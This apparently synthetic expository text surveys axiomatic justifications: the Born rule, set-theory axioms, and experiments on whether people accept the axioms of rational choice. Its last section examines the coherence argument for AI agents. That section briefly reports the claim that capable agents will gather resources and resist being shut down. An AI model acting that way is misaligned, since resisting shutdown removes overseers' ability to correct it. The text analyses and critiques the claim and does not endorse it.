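All four solutions depend only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that this restriction has drawn criticism. If Yara had spent a year persuading the school to lend the studio, most people would think she deserved more of the time, but no solution of this kind could reflect her effort.

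## Derivations of the Born rule in quantum mechanics

Nobody disputes the Born rule for quantum probabilities, whereas bargaining theorists disagree about which formula to use. Max Born proposed the rule in 1926, and experiments have confirmed it, in some cases to 13 decimal places (Adlam and Barandes, *Against Many Worlds*, 2026). Uniqueness theorems about the rule are meant to explain why quantum probabilities follow it.

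Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system by a vector of length 1. Each outcome of a complete measurement corresponds to a direction, and these directions are at right angles to one another. An outcome's amplitude is the component of the state vector in that outcome's direction, and it can be negative or complex. By the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, so outcomes with amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3) have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

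Amplitudes can cancel. If an atom can reach a detector through either of two slits, with amplitudes 0.3 and −0.3, it never reaches the detector, although either amplitude alone would give it a 9% chance. The amplitudes therefore can't simply express ignorance about which slit the atom went through.

Textbooks usually present the Born rule as a separate postulate about measurement. Between measurements, the state changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. Many physicists would like to derive the rule from the rest of the theory. Those who accept the many-worlds interpretation have a special reason to, because they hold that the Schrödinger equation is the only law and that every outcome occurs, so it isn't obvious what a probability could be.

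### Gleason's theorem

In 1957 the mathematician Andrew Gleason asked which assignments of probabilities to directions are possible. Suppose every direction gets a non-negative number, and the numbers for any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 1. Gleason proved that in three or more dimensions, exactly one density matrix ρ gives every direction x its number as ⟨x|ρ|x⟩. This is the general form of the Born rule, which reduces to the squared amplitude when some direction has probability 1.

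Gleason's theorem assumes that an outcome's probability depends on its direction in Hilbert space and not on which other directions complete the measurement. This assumption, called non-contextuality, excludes most rival rules. For example, if probabilities were proportional to the fourth powers of the amplitudes instead of the squares, an outcome with amplitude √½ would have probability 2/3 when the other two outcomes have amplitudes ½ and ½. Rotating the other two directions until their amplitudes are √½ and 0 would lower that probability to 1/2, although the first outcome's direction and amplitude would be unchanged.

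A special case shows why the square survives. Let the probability be a function f of the squared amplitude, with f(0) = 0. Squared amplitudes of x, y and 1 − x − y give f(x) + f(y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1, while x + y, 0 and 1 − x − y give f(x + y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

This is Cauchy's equation again, and because probabilities are bounded, f(x) = x. Gleason's own proof is much harder because it doesn't assume that probabilities depend on amplitudes, or even that the system has a state. *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (Barnum, Caves and colleagues, 1999) considers Gleason's theorem the best derivation of the rule because it yields both the possible states and their probabilities.

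Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, gives more credit to additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add, than to non-contextuality. Zhang shows that neither condition implies the other. For example, giving each of N outcomes a probability of 1/N is additive within every measurement but contextual, since an outcome's probability depends on how many others there are. The proof needs both conditions, but a critic could reasonably question only non-contextuality, since hardly anyone who accepts that outcomes have probabilities would deny that those probabilities add.

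### Two dimensions and Busch's theorem

In two dimensions, each direction has only one perpendicular partner, so choosing one direction fixes the whole basis and non-contextuality adds no constraint. The fourth-power rule therefore satisfies all of Gleason's conditions. It assigns probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 to outcomes with amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3). The theorem about local scoring rules fails for two outcomes for a similar reason.

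*Why qubits are exceptional in Gleason's theorem* describes a family of alternatives to the Born rule for a qubit. If the angle between an electron's spin and the measured direction is θ, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of (1 + cos θ)/2. Replacing cos θ with its cube, or with many other functions, still gives probabilities that add up to 1. At 60°, the Born rule gives 3/4 and the cubic rule gives 9/16. Since the cubic rule is continuous, adding a continuity condition cannot make the theorem hold for qubits.

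*Quantum states and generalized observables* (Busch, 2003) extended Gleason's theorem to two dimensions, where the original fails, by considering more measurements. These generalized measurements include noisy ones and random choices between ordinary ones. Each outcome corresponds to an operator called an effect. Busch assigned a probability to every effect and required the probabilities to add whenever the effects can belong to the same measurement.

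Two procedures show how this excludes the cubic rule:

- Toss a fair coin, measure the spin 60° to the left or right of vertical accordingly, and report "yes" if the result is up.
- Measure the spin vertically, and report "yes" with probability 3/4 if it is up and 1/4 if it is down.

Both procedures have the same effect for "yes", so Busch's theorem requires "yes" to have the same probability in both. For an electron whose spin points up, the Born rule gives 3/4 in both cases. The cubic rule gives 9/16 for the first and 3/4 for the second.

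Busch's proof is also short. It shows that the probability is linear by the same argument as the proof for the logarithm, but uses the fact that probabilities are never negative instead of assuming continuity. Every linear assignment of this kind comes from a density matrix.

Busch's theorem needs a stronger axiom, because its non-contextuality covers different laboratory procedures as long as they have the same effect. Wright and Weigert weakened this requirement in *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (2018), which needs only random choices between ordinary measurements, like the two procedures above. But the formalism treats those two procedures as equivalent because the Born rule gives them the same statistics, so someone who doubted the rule could ask why they should be equivalent.

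### Betting in a branching world

Gleason and Busch assume that outcomes have probabilities. Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, have to explain why they do. If the Schrödinger equation also governs observers, someone who measures a spin ends up in a state with two parts, one in which they see "up" and one in which they see "down". Interaction with the surroundings, known as decoherence, soon makes interference between the parts negligible, and each develops like a separate world, or branch. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) argues that this is what current quantum mechanics describes, and that no rival reproduces its full range of predictions.

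If the outcomes up and down have amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3), the probability of up is 2/3 under the Born rule, but there seem to be just two branches, so counting them would give 1/2. Wallace denies that branches can be counted. A finer description of the world can turn 100 branches into 10,000, and the ratio of up branches to down branches need not stay even roughly the same.

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, asked how a rational person would bet on such a measurement. Let V(x, y) be the sure payoff that is exactly as good as a game paying x on the first outcome and y on the second, with payoffs in units of utility. Deutsch assumed that adding a fixed amount to both payoffs adds it to V, and that reversing both payoffs' signs reverses the sign of V. Subtracting 10 from both payoffs in a game that pays 10 and 0 gives V(0, −10) = V(10, 0) − 10. Reversing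 the signs gives

V(0, 10) = 10 − V(10, 0).

Deutsch took the two games to have the same value when the amplitudes are equal, so that value must be 5. The general case reduces to this one because a second system can be used to split an outcome with a larger amplitude into several with equal amplitudes.

Barnum and colleagues found a hidden assumption in the first step. Deutsch's notation didn't distinguish the game that pays 10 on the first outcome from the game that pays 10 on the second, so he never argued that the two have equal value. If the first outcome always happened, V(10, 0) would be 10 and V(0, 10) would be 0, which also satisfies the equation. If exchanging payoffs made no difference even when the amplitudes were unequal, the value would be 5 there too, and every possible outcome would count equally. They argued that until something connects amplitudes with probabilities, the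 exchange is as well justified for unequal amplitudes as for equal ones.

### Wallace's axioms

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaced the hidden assumption with explicit ones. Some concern what an agent can do: deliver any reward in any branch, split a branch in any proportions, erase the record of how a reward came about, and make slight changes to any available act. The others concern preferences:

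1. Ordering: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Diachronic consistency: if the agent's future selves in every branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now.
3. Macrostate indifference: microscopic differences that don't affect the large-scale state don't matter.
4. Branching indifference: further branching doesn't matter if it leaves every reward the same.
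5. State supervenience: preferences depend only on the physical states that acts produce.
6. Continuity: sufficiently small changes to two acts never reverse a preference between them.

Suppose two outcomes have equal amplitudes, and one game pays a prize on the first while another pays it on the second. If the agent's future selves erase the record of the outcome and keep only the prize, both games end in the same physical state, so by state supervenience they are equally good. By branching indifference, the future selves don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the original games are equally good too. Deutsch had assumed this equality.

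Now suppose the agent gets the prize with amplitude √(2/3) and nothing with amplitude √(1/3). Splitting the prize branch into two equal branches gives each an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal amplitude, two with the prize. The agent is indifferent to the split, so the original game is as good as one that gives the prize in two of three equal branches. The rest of the proof resembles that of the expected utility theorem, with squared amplitudes as the probabilities and diachronic consistency taking the place of the independence axiom.

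Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together rule out giving every branch equal weight. Suppose a prize worth 1 goes to one of two branches. With equal weights, the expected value is 1/2. If the winner then makes another two-outcome measurement that doesn't affect the prize, two of the three branches contain the prize, and the expected value rises to 2/3. By branching indifference, the winner doesn't care about the extra measurement, but an agent who weights branches equally would pay beforehand to have it made, which violates diachronic consistency.

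Wallace shows which axioms exclude several other rules.

| Rival rule | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| Count every branch equally | branching indifference or diachronic consistency |
| Multiply each branch's squared amplitude by the agent's body weight there | diachronic consistency |
| Apply the Born rule to a state other than the real one | state supervenience |
| Let an outcome's probability depend on what else is measured | state supervenience |
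| Never accept any chance of a terrible outcome | continuity |

The derivation in the fourth row uses another form of Gleason's axiom, non-contextuality. In many-worlds, measurements are ordinary physical processes, and the same process can count as a measurement of different quantities. A contextual rule could therefore give the same act two different values, depending on how the act is described. This is a better argument for non-contextuality than Gleason offered, but it assumes that preferences may depend only on the physical state.

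### Are the axioms demands of rationality?

The philosopher David Albert jokingly proposed the body-weight rule, reasoning that there is more of the agent in branches where the agent is fatter. Wallace replies that an agent who followed it would want their future selves who win to gain weight and those who lose to diet, against the wishes of both. Since branching happens constantly, the agent would always be in conflict with their future selves and couldn't carry out plans. This is a fair answer to Albert's rule, but the axiom also forbids milder conflicts that people live with.

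Huw Price's objection is more serious. Since all of the agent's successors will exist, perhaps justice forbids the agent to let one suffer for the benefit of the rest. Wallace answers that a suitable utility function can give great weight to suffering, and that refusing every trade-off violates continuity. But an agent could accept some trade-offs and still give extra weight to the worst-off branches, as Buchak's theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This satisfies continuity but violates diachronic consistency, which reopens the dispute about independence. Such an agent could still measure branches by their squared amplitudes, so the objection threatens expected utility more than the Born rule.

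Adrian Kent argued in 2009 that rationality doesn't require Wallace's axioms, and that building a precise decision theory on branches without precise boundaries makes no sense. An updated version of *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) makes the more general point that Wallace proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. It does acknowledge that the 2009 version of Wallace's argument improves on an earlier one by deriving, rather than assuming, a principle that explicitly mentions squared amplitudes.

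Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone in a branching world should follow such axioms. Saying that people who follow them will probably fare better presupposes probability, and in some branches people ignore the axioms and prosper. Wallace points out that ordinary decision theory has a similar gap, because it postulates that people should match their degrees of belief to known objective probabilities. This reply has some force, because even in a single world, "you will probably do better" persuades only someone who already cares about what is probable.

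Critics also object to the appeal to symmetry. A round dartboard looks the same after any rotation, but this doesn't determine where darts will land unless the throws are symmetric too. In many-worlds, no process selects one branch, so nothing corresponds to the throw. Wallace draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that in a single world, something has to break the symmetry between two equal outcomes, so the symmetry can't guarantee equal probabilities, whereas if both outcomes occur, nothing breaks it. His argument explains why a preference between the two branches would be arbitrary, but not why an agent who knows that both will occur should be uncertain about anything.

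*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) reports a further objection, made by David Baker in 2007, that the proof is circular. The proof requires branches, which decoherence produces only approximately. Physicists ignore the remaining interference because its amplitude is tiny, but if tiny amplitudes are negligible because they are improbable, the proof already assumes the Born rule.

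According to Adlam and Barandes, Wallace answers that structures with tiny amplitudes aren't robustly present at all. Scientists make comparable approximations elsewhere, for example when they treat a slightly flattened planet as a sphere. Adlam and Barandes reply that we can use Newton's theory to calculate how much this approximation changes what we would observe, whereas the derivation was itself supposed to establish what a small amplitude means for observation. This objection seems the hardest to answer by adjusting the axioms, because it concerns the branches that the axioms are about.

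*A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) still describes recovering the Born rule as a research project for Everett's followers. Some of them prefer to postulate the rule. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) does so, citing David Papineau's argument that many-worlds shouldn't have to explain probability better than other theories do. Adlam and Barandes object that branches and observers aren't among the theory's basic ingredients, so a basic law can't assign probabilities to them. Postulating the rule also gives up a claimed advantage of many-worlds, that it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation.

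### Zurek's symmetry argument

The physicist Wojciech Zurek based his derivation on entanglement instead of bets. Suppose an electron is entangled with its environment, with equal amplitudes for spin up with environment state E₁ and spin down with environment state E₂. Each spin outcome is then as probable as the environment state paired with it.

Exchanging up and down doesn't affect the environment, so E₁ keeps its probability, and down, which now accompanies E₁, gets the probability that up had. Then exchanging E₁ and E₂ doesn't affect the electron, so down keeps its new probability. But the combined state is now the same as at the beginning, so down must also have its original probability. Up and down were therefore equally probable. The result for unequal amplitudes again follows by splitting.

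Schlosshauer and Fine, in *On Zurek's derivation of the Born rule*, considered the approach promising but listed several assumptions behind it, including that paired states such as up and E₁ are equally probable and that acting on the environment alone can't change the electron's probabilities. They concluded that a derivation of probabilities has to assume some notion of probability. The assumption about the environment plays much the same role as non-contextuality, but it has independent support when the environment is far away, because violating it would allow people to send signals faster than light.

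Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), thought Zurek had shown that the Born rule was the only sensible measure but had not explained why a deterministic theory has probabilities. They proposed that after a measurement, an observer who hasn't yet seen the result can be uncertain which branch they are in. This gives the probabilities something to describe, but only between the branching and the observation, and a bettor has to decide before the branching.

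### Deriving measurement from the rest of the theory

Masanes, Galley and Müller (2018), in *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are operationally redundant*, derive both the Born rule and the rule for how a state changes after a measurement. They start from the usual postulates about states, their evolution and how systems combine, and add the assumption that, for a system with finitely many dimensions, finitely many numbers are enough to describe any random mixture of states. They don't assume many worlds, or that measurements correspond to directions or operators.

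*On Two Recent Approaches to the Born Rule* (2021) argues that the result is closer to Gleason's theorem than it appears, because the postulates about vectors could equally be read as postulates about measurement outcomes. Kent objected in 2023 that the measurement postulates are not redundant, and gave other measurement rules as counterexamples.

*Causal Consistency Selects the Born Rule* (2025) works with a wider class of theories and derives the rule mainly from two principles. One is that nobody can send a signal merely by choosing a measurement on a distant system. The other, purification, is that every mixed state is part of a pure state of some larger system. The derivation also holds in two dimensions. The ban on signalling is easier to defend than non-contextuality because it has a direct physical meaning, but a critic could question purification, which is a distinctive feature of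 quantum theory.

In their *Response to "The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant"* (2023), Masanes and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption about finitely many numbers doesn't follow from their general framework. They ask whether dropping it would allow a consistent alternative to the Born rule. If so, the assumption rules out a rival theory, even though it looks like a regularity condition.

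## How axioms are justified, from set theory to rational choice

Disputes over the Born rule, like those over bargaining and expected utility, tend to end at an axiom that one side finds natural and the other doesn't. Set theorists have argued for more than a century about how to proceed when this happens. Most of mathematics rests on their axioms, so they can't prove the axioms from anything more basic and have had to decide what else counts as a reason to believe one.

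Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, surveys the reasons mathematicians have given for the axioms of set theory and distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic ones. Intrinsic reasons appeal to the concept of a set, which seems to include extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are the same set. Extrinsic reasons appeal to an axiom's consequences or to its connections with other theories. Maddy shows that mathematicians have also given extrinsic reasons for most of the standard axioms, although textbooks often suggest that these have intrinsic support and that only newer candidates need the extrinsic kind. Some defend even extensionality as simpler and more convenient than the alternatives.

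Bertrand Russell defended extrinsic reasons in a 1907 lecture on what he called the regressive method. He argued that we believe 2 + 2 = 4 independently of any derivation from the axioms of logic, and that logicians believe those axioms largely because arithmetic follows from them, much as physicists believe a general law because of the observations it explains.

### The axiom of choice

The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, some set contains exactly one member of each. This is obvious for finite collections, but the axiom also covers infinite ones, even when nobody can state a rule for picking the members. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo used it to prove that every set has an ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first member. Many mathematicians objected. In 1908 Zermelo replied to them and published a list of axioms for set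 theory, mainly to secure this proof.

The first axioms of set theory therefore look tailored to a theorem that Zermelo already wanted, but he had other support for the axiom of choice. His intrinsic argument was that mathematicians had long used the axiom without stating it, and that only its self-evidence could explain this. Some of its harshest critics, including Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, had used it themselves without noticing. His extrinsic argument was that mathematics needed the axiom, and he listed seven theorems that depended on it.

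As Maddy recounts, B. L. van der Waerden used the axiom of choice in his 1930 textbook *Modern Algebra*. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the second edition, but algebraists protested so strongly at what they had lost that he restored it in the third. Their protest is good extrinsic evidence for the axiom because they wanted it for their own theorems, not for Zermelo's. But the axiom also has consequences that few people would want, such as Hamel's discontinuous additive functions, so not all its consequences count in its favour.

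### Determinacy

The standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. In an essay on this problem, published in 1947 and revised in 1964, Kurt Gödel argued that mathematicians could accept a new axiom even if it wasn't intrinsically necessary. It would need many consequences that they could check, especially results they could already prove without it in a more difficult way. They should then accept it at least in the sense in which they accept a well-established physical theory.

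Some candidates, called large cardinal axioms, assert that enormous infinite sets exist. The idea that the universe of sets should be as rich as possible gives them some intrinsic support. Determinacy axioms had no intrinsic support when set theorists first proposed them. These axioms concern games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set chosen in advance. A game is determined if one player has a winning strategy. The axiom of choice implies that some of these games are not determined, so set theorists consider a restricted axiom that covers only sets they can construct from the real numbers in a specified way. In *Believing the Axioms. II*, Maddy (1988) quotes leading supporters of this axiom who deny that it is self-evident.

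They favoured determinacy for its consequences, some of which concern the projective sets. These are the sets one can build from simple sets of real numbers by repeatedly taking complements and projections (shadows of higher-dimensional sets). Determinacy implies that every projective set is measurable, so the non-measurable sets that the axiom of choice produces must be more complicated. The projective sets come in levels, each with two classes, and a useful property called reduction holds for one class at each level. In the cases that the standard axioms settle, the class with this property alternates from one level to the next. Determinacy implies that the alternation continues through all the levels, as many set theorists, including Gödel, had expected before anyone found the proof.

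Determinacy had only extrinsic support until set theorists showed that it follows from large cardinal axioms, which have some intrinsic support. In 1970 Donald Martin derived determinacy for a simple class of games from one such axiom, and by the end of the 1980s Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin had derived the rest from stronger ones.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, however, because nobody can check by observation whether the favoured class keeps alternating. A rival axiom, the axiom of constructibility, admits only sets that can be defined step by step from earlier ones. It settles the same question just as definitely, but implies that the alternation stops. Anyone who counts this against constructibility needs a prior view of how sets of real numbers ought to behave, which is close to an intrinsic reason.

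Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* that the usual distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons is neither well demarcated nor precise. Gödel's changing view of the axiom of constructibility illustrates the difficulty. In 1938 he called it a natural completion of the axioms, but by 1944 he thought it conflicted with the concept of set. Maddy suggests that he may have changed his mind partly because he had come to doubt the continuum hypothesis, which constructibility implies. If so, a consequence of the axiom influenced his view of what the concept of set contained.

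Another objection is that an axiom can be useful without being true. *Maddy and Mathematics* argues that Maddy's later naturalism, on which mathematics should be judged only by mathematical considerations, does not provide the intended justification.

### Axioms that are equivalent to the formula

Theorists defend the axioms of rational choice on both intrinsic and extrinsic grounds. Savage gave an intrinsic reason for independence when he argued that a lottery ticket that pays the same prize under either option is irrelevant to the choice. Others give an extrinsic reason: independence leads to expected utility, which is simple and easy to apply.

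The extrinsic defence raises a difficulty for characterization theorems that Zermelo didn't face. The axiom of choice has many consequences besides the theorem he wanted, but the axioms in a characterization theorem are together equivalent to the formula, so they have no consequences that it lacks. If we accept the axioms because they yield expected utility, the theorem adds nothing to the case for expected utility. It would be better to defend the formula directly by its results, as Shannon did when he justified entropy by its implications.

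Suppose someone who hasn't heard of the theorem is 90% confident in the axioms and 40% confident in the formula. Once they learn that the two are equivalent, they must be equally confident in both, but the theorem doesn't determine whether that confidence should be 90%, 40% or something in between. If they reached 90% by thinking about the axioms alone, they have a reason to be more confident in the formula. But if they relied on the formula's successes, raising their confidence in the formula for this reason would count the same evidence twice.

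Gilboa and colleagues ask how proving a theory equivalent to a set of axioms could help economists describe behaviour. If 78% of people make choices consistent with maximizing utility, then exactly 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms, so the theorem can't make the theory more accurate. They conclude that axiomatizations work as rhetoric, meaning honest persuasion rather than trickery. Someone may dislike attaching numbers to feelings but readily agree that choices should be complete and transitive. The theorem then shows them that accepting these axioms commits them to choices consistent with maximizing utility.

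Gilboa and colleagues also compare this to a framing effect, in which people judge the same thing differently depending on its description. The comparison is apt, but people who judge equivalent descriptions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, and they could be wrong about the axioms.

Their main historical example is the debate over expected utility between 1948 and 1951. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz at first saw no reason to give the theory special status among the many possible kinds of preference. Arguments about the axioms changed their minds, especially in letters from Savage, who showed that independence follows from the sure-thing principle. Nobody could yet know how useful the theory would be in economics, or how often people would violate it in experiments, so they had to judge it almost entirely by its axioms.

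Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, succeeded with only a sketch of an axiomatization because it predicted simple choices well. Axioms became important when economists needed to extend the theory to lotteries with more outcomes, where experiments are harder to interpret. Economists had not yet settled on a formula for this extension, and a dominance axiom, which forbids choosing a lottery that another one beats at every prize level, gave them a reason to weight probabilities as Quiggin had.

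The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that general principles and particular judgments can support each other. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by their agreement with the inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by their agreement with the rules. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls later called the result reflective equilibrium and applied the idea to ethics. On this view, a representation theorem is useful because it connects opinions about general principles with opinions about particular choices. If someone formed these opinions separately, agreement between them is evidence for both.

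This is a good reply, but people who start with different opinions can reach different equilibria, and nothing in the method guarantees that they will all accept the independence axiom.

### Savage's lunch with Allais

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, Allais asked him to make the two choices that now bear Allais's name, and Savage violated one of the axioms without noticing, though he was a leading defender of it. The reverse had happened with the axiom of choice, which its critics had used without noticing.

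In 1954 Savage wrote that he still felt attracted to his original answers but believed that reversing the second one had corrected an error. Dietrich and colleagues stress that he changed his mind by picturing the gambles as numbered tickets, not by telling himself that rationality required it. They regard this as a real example of someone coming to satisfy an axiom through reasoning.

They don't think it entitles economists to correct other people's choices. An axiom can show that a set of choices is inconsistent, but not which choice is the mistake. Savage could also have satisfied his axiom by keeping his second answer and changing his first to give up the certain prize.

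### Do people accept the axioms?

Gilboa proposed in 2010 that someone's behaviour is rational for them if they don't want to change it after seeing it analysed. By this standard, experiments can test whether an axiom is a requirement of rationality for the people who violate it.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like Allais's, with no money at stake, and then showed them arguments for and against their answers. Few changed their minds. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments meeting modern standards confirmed this result.

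Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a more favourable result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* by asking people about the axioms first. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms written as rules about coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each axiom, subjects decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. The list also included the opposite of each axiom, to test whether people would endorse any rule they were shown. Subjects then chose between actual lotteries. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

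About 85% of people endorsed each axiom, and about 10% endorsed its opposite. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. Yet three-quarters of those who endorsed independence later violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had endorsed an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who hadn't.

The researchers repeated the test for independence online with 500 people. The table shows how most subjects dealt with the conflicts; the remaining few per cent made other changes.

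| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes. The overall figures support this, but those for independence are less convincing. Online participants who had endorsed the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit that rule as often as those who had endorsed independence changed theirs to fit independence. Inattention may explain some of the changes toward the opposite rule, but then it may also explain some of the changes toward independence.

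The online subjects also took a test of whether they check their first, intuitive answer to a question. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If reflection led people to accept independence, one would expect the high scorers to favor changing their choices more strongly than the low scorers did.

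Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations of only two of the six axioms as mistakes: transitivity, and the condition that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

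Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules from Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, since these might have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They let subjects revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret. Only 40% of their 237 subjects endorsed branch independence, the axiom that the usual Allais choices violate, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Across four axioms, about a quarter of the cases were violations with a clear interpretation. In 70% of these, the subject kept violating the axiom and ended up not endorsing it, which Herweg and colleagues classify as intentional.

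That 70% may be too high, because choosing for oneself doesn't always mean rejecting a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision. But the fall from 82% to 40% shows that how an experimenter presents an axiom strongly affects how many people accept it. People's endorsement of an axiom in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that they would still accept it after seeing what it implies.

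### Signs of a tailored axiom

Gilboa and colleagues imagine an economist who requires independence only for lotteries whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars. This is logically a safer assumption than ordinary independence, since everyone who satisfies the full axiom also satisfies the restricted one. Yet it makes readers suspicious, because they expect theorists to propose the simplest condition that works. They infer that the economist has found counterexamples with other prizes, and they see no reason why lotteries with prime prizes should be free of them.

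If the economist instead excluded lotteries with probabilities between 0 and 10%, the restriction would be easier to accept, because experiments show that people have trouble understanding small probabilities. A condition can therefore look odd without being tailored to the result, but its author should be able to explain the odd part without mentioning the result. The squared weights in the grouping rule for Tsallis entropy can be explained this way, but most other powers can't.

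Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001) opens with a user's guide that covers common mistakes in formulating axioms. It discusses both the conceptual and the logical independence of axioms. Rachmilevitch's bargaining condition shows why logical independence isn't enough. The condition refers to the solutions it helps to derive, yet it is logically independent of Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives, since the egalitarian solution satisfies only Nash's axiom and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies only Rachmilevitch's condition.

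An axiom also gains support when people use it for another purpose, as algebraists used the axiom of choice. The dominance axiom has this kind of support. Besides its part in the extension of prospect theory, it is one of Quiggin's axioms for rank-dependent utility, and people can apply it to a choice between two lotteries without thinking of any theory.

Tailoring axioms to produce a usable model is sometimes acceptable. Dekel and Lipman's *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (2009) describes how a theorist might model temptation. The theorist first decides which behaviour counts as temptation, then adds assumptions that simplify the model and seem either true or unrelated to temptation, and finally derives a formula. Other economists can use the resulting theorem to see exactly what behaviour the formula describes. The tailoring would be a problem only if someone cited the theorem as proof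 that temptation must have this formula.

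## What the theorems support in arguments about AI agents

Experiments can show whether people accept the axioms of rational choice, but arguments about AI rely on the claim that capable AI agents will satisfy these axioms, whether or not anyone thinks they should. The usual reason for expecting this is that an agent that violates the axioms needlessly gives up things it wants.

### The coherence argument

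Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a well-known version of this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, it will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would get it more of something it wants and no less of anything else.
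2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies, at least not in ways that people can detect.
3. So they will look to us like expected-utility maximizers.

Many authors add that such agents will gather resources and resist being shut down. Only step 1 could be a theorem. Step 2 is a prediction about what training will produce, or about how agents will modify themselves, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The claim about resources and shutdown is a further prediction, about which utility functions the agents will have.

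One of Yudkowsky's best cases for step 1 is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three people, moving the money would save more lives. If no reallocation would save more lives, the spending fits a single price per life, apart from complications over large purchases. But this example assumes a complete ranking, because the administrator always prefers to save more lives.

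The theorems usually cited don't prove step 1 in general. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and Cox's theorem is about beliefs. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses. For example, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 would trade an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the bet at 1.04 apples. But these theorems constrain only the probabilities someone bets with, not what they want.

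Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, it states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. Yudkowsky points to it as the real argument for expected utility and describes the essay's own examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* likewise suggests only that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" of this sort.

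In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and concluded that none establishes step 1. Defenders answer that critics concentrate on von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem takes probabilities as given, when the case rests on results like Wald's. Wald's theorem does derive the probabilities, but it assumes that the agent can already rank every result it might get in each circumstance, so it can't show that an agent without a complete ranking will lose anything.

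### A money pump with prices

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. In Yudkowsky's example, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the customer has a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay a cent to trade their slice for one they prefer. Each round of trades, from mushroom to pineapple to onion and back to mushroom, costs them three cents, so after 33 rounds they have a mushroom slice and one cent.

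A customer who knew there would be only three offers could avoid this. They would foresee swapping onion for mushroom at the end, so they would stop at pineapple, having paid one cent for a slice they prefer to the original.

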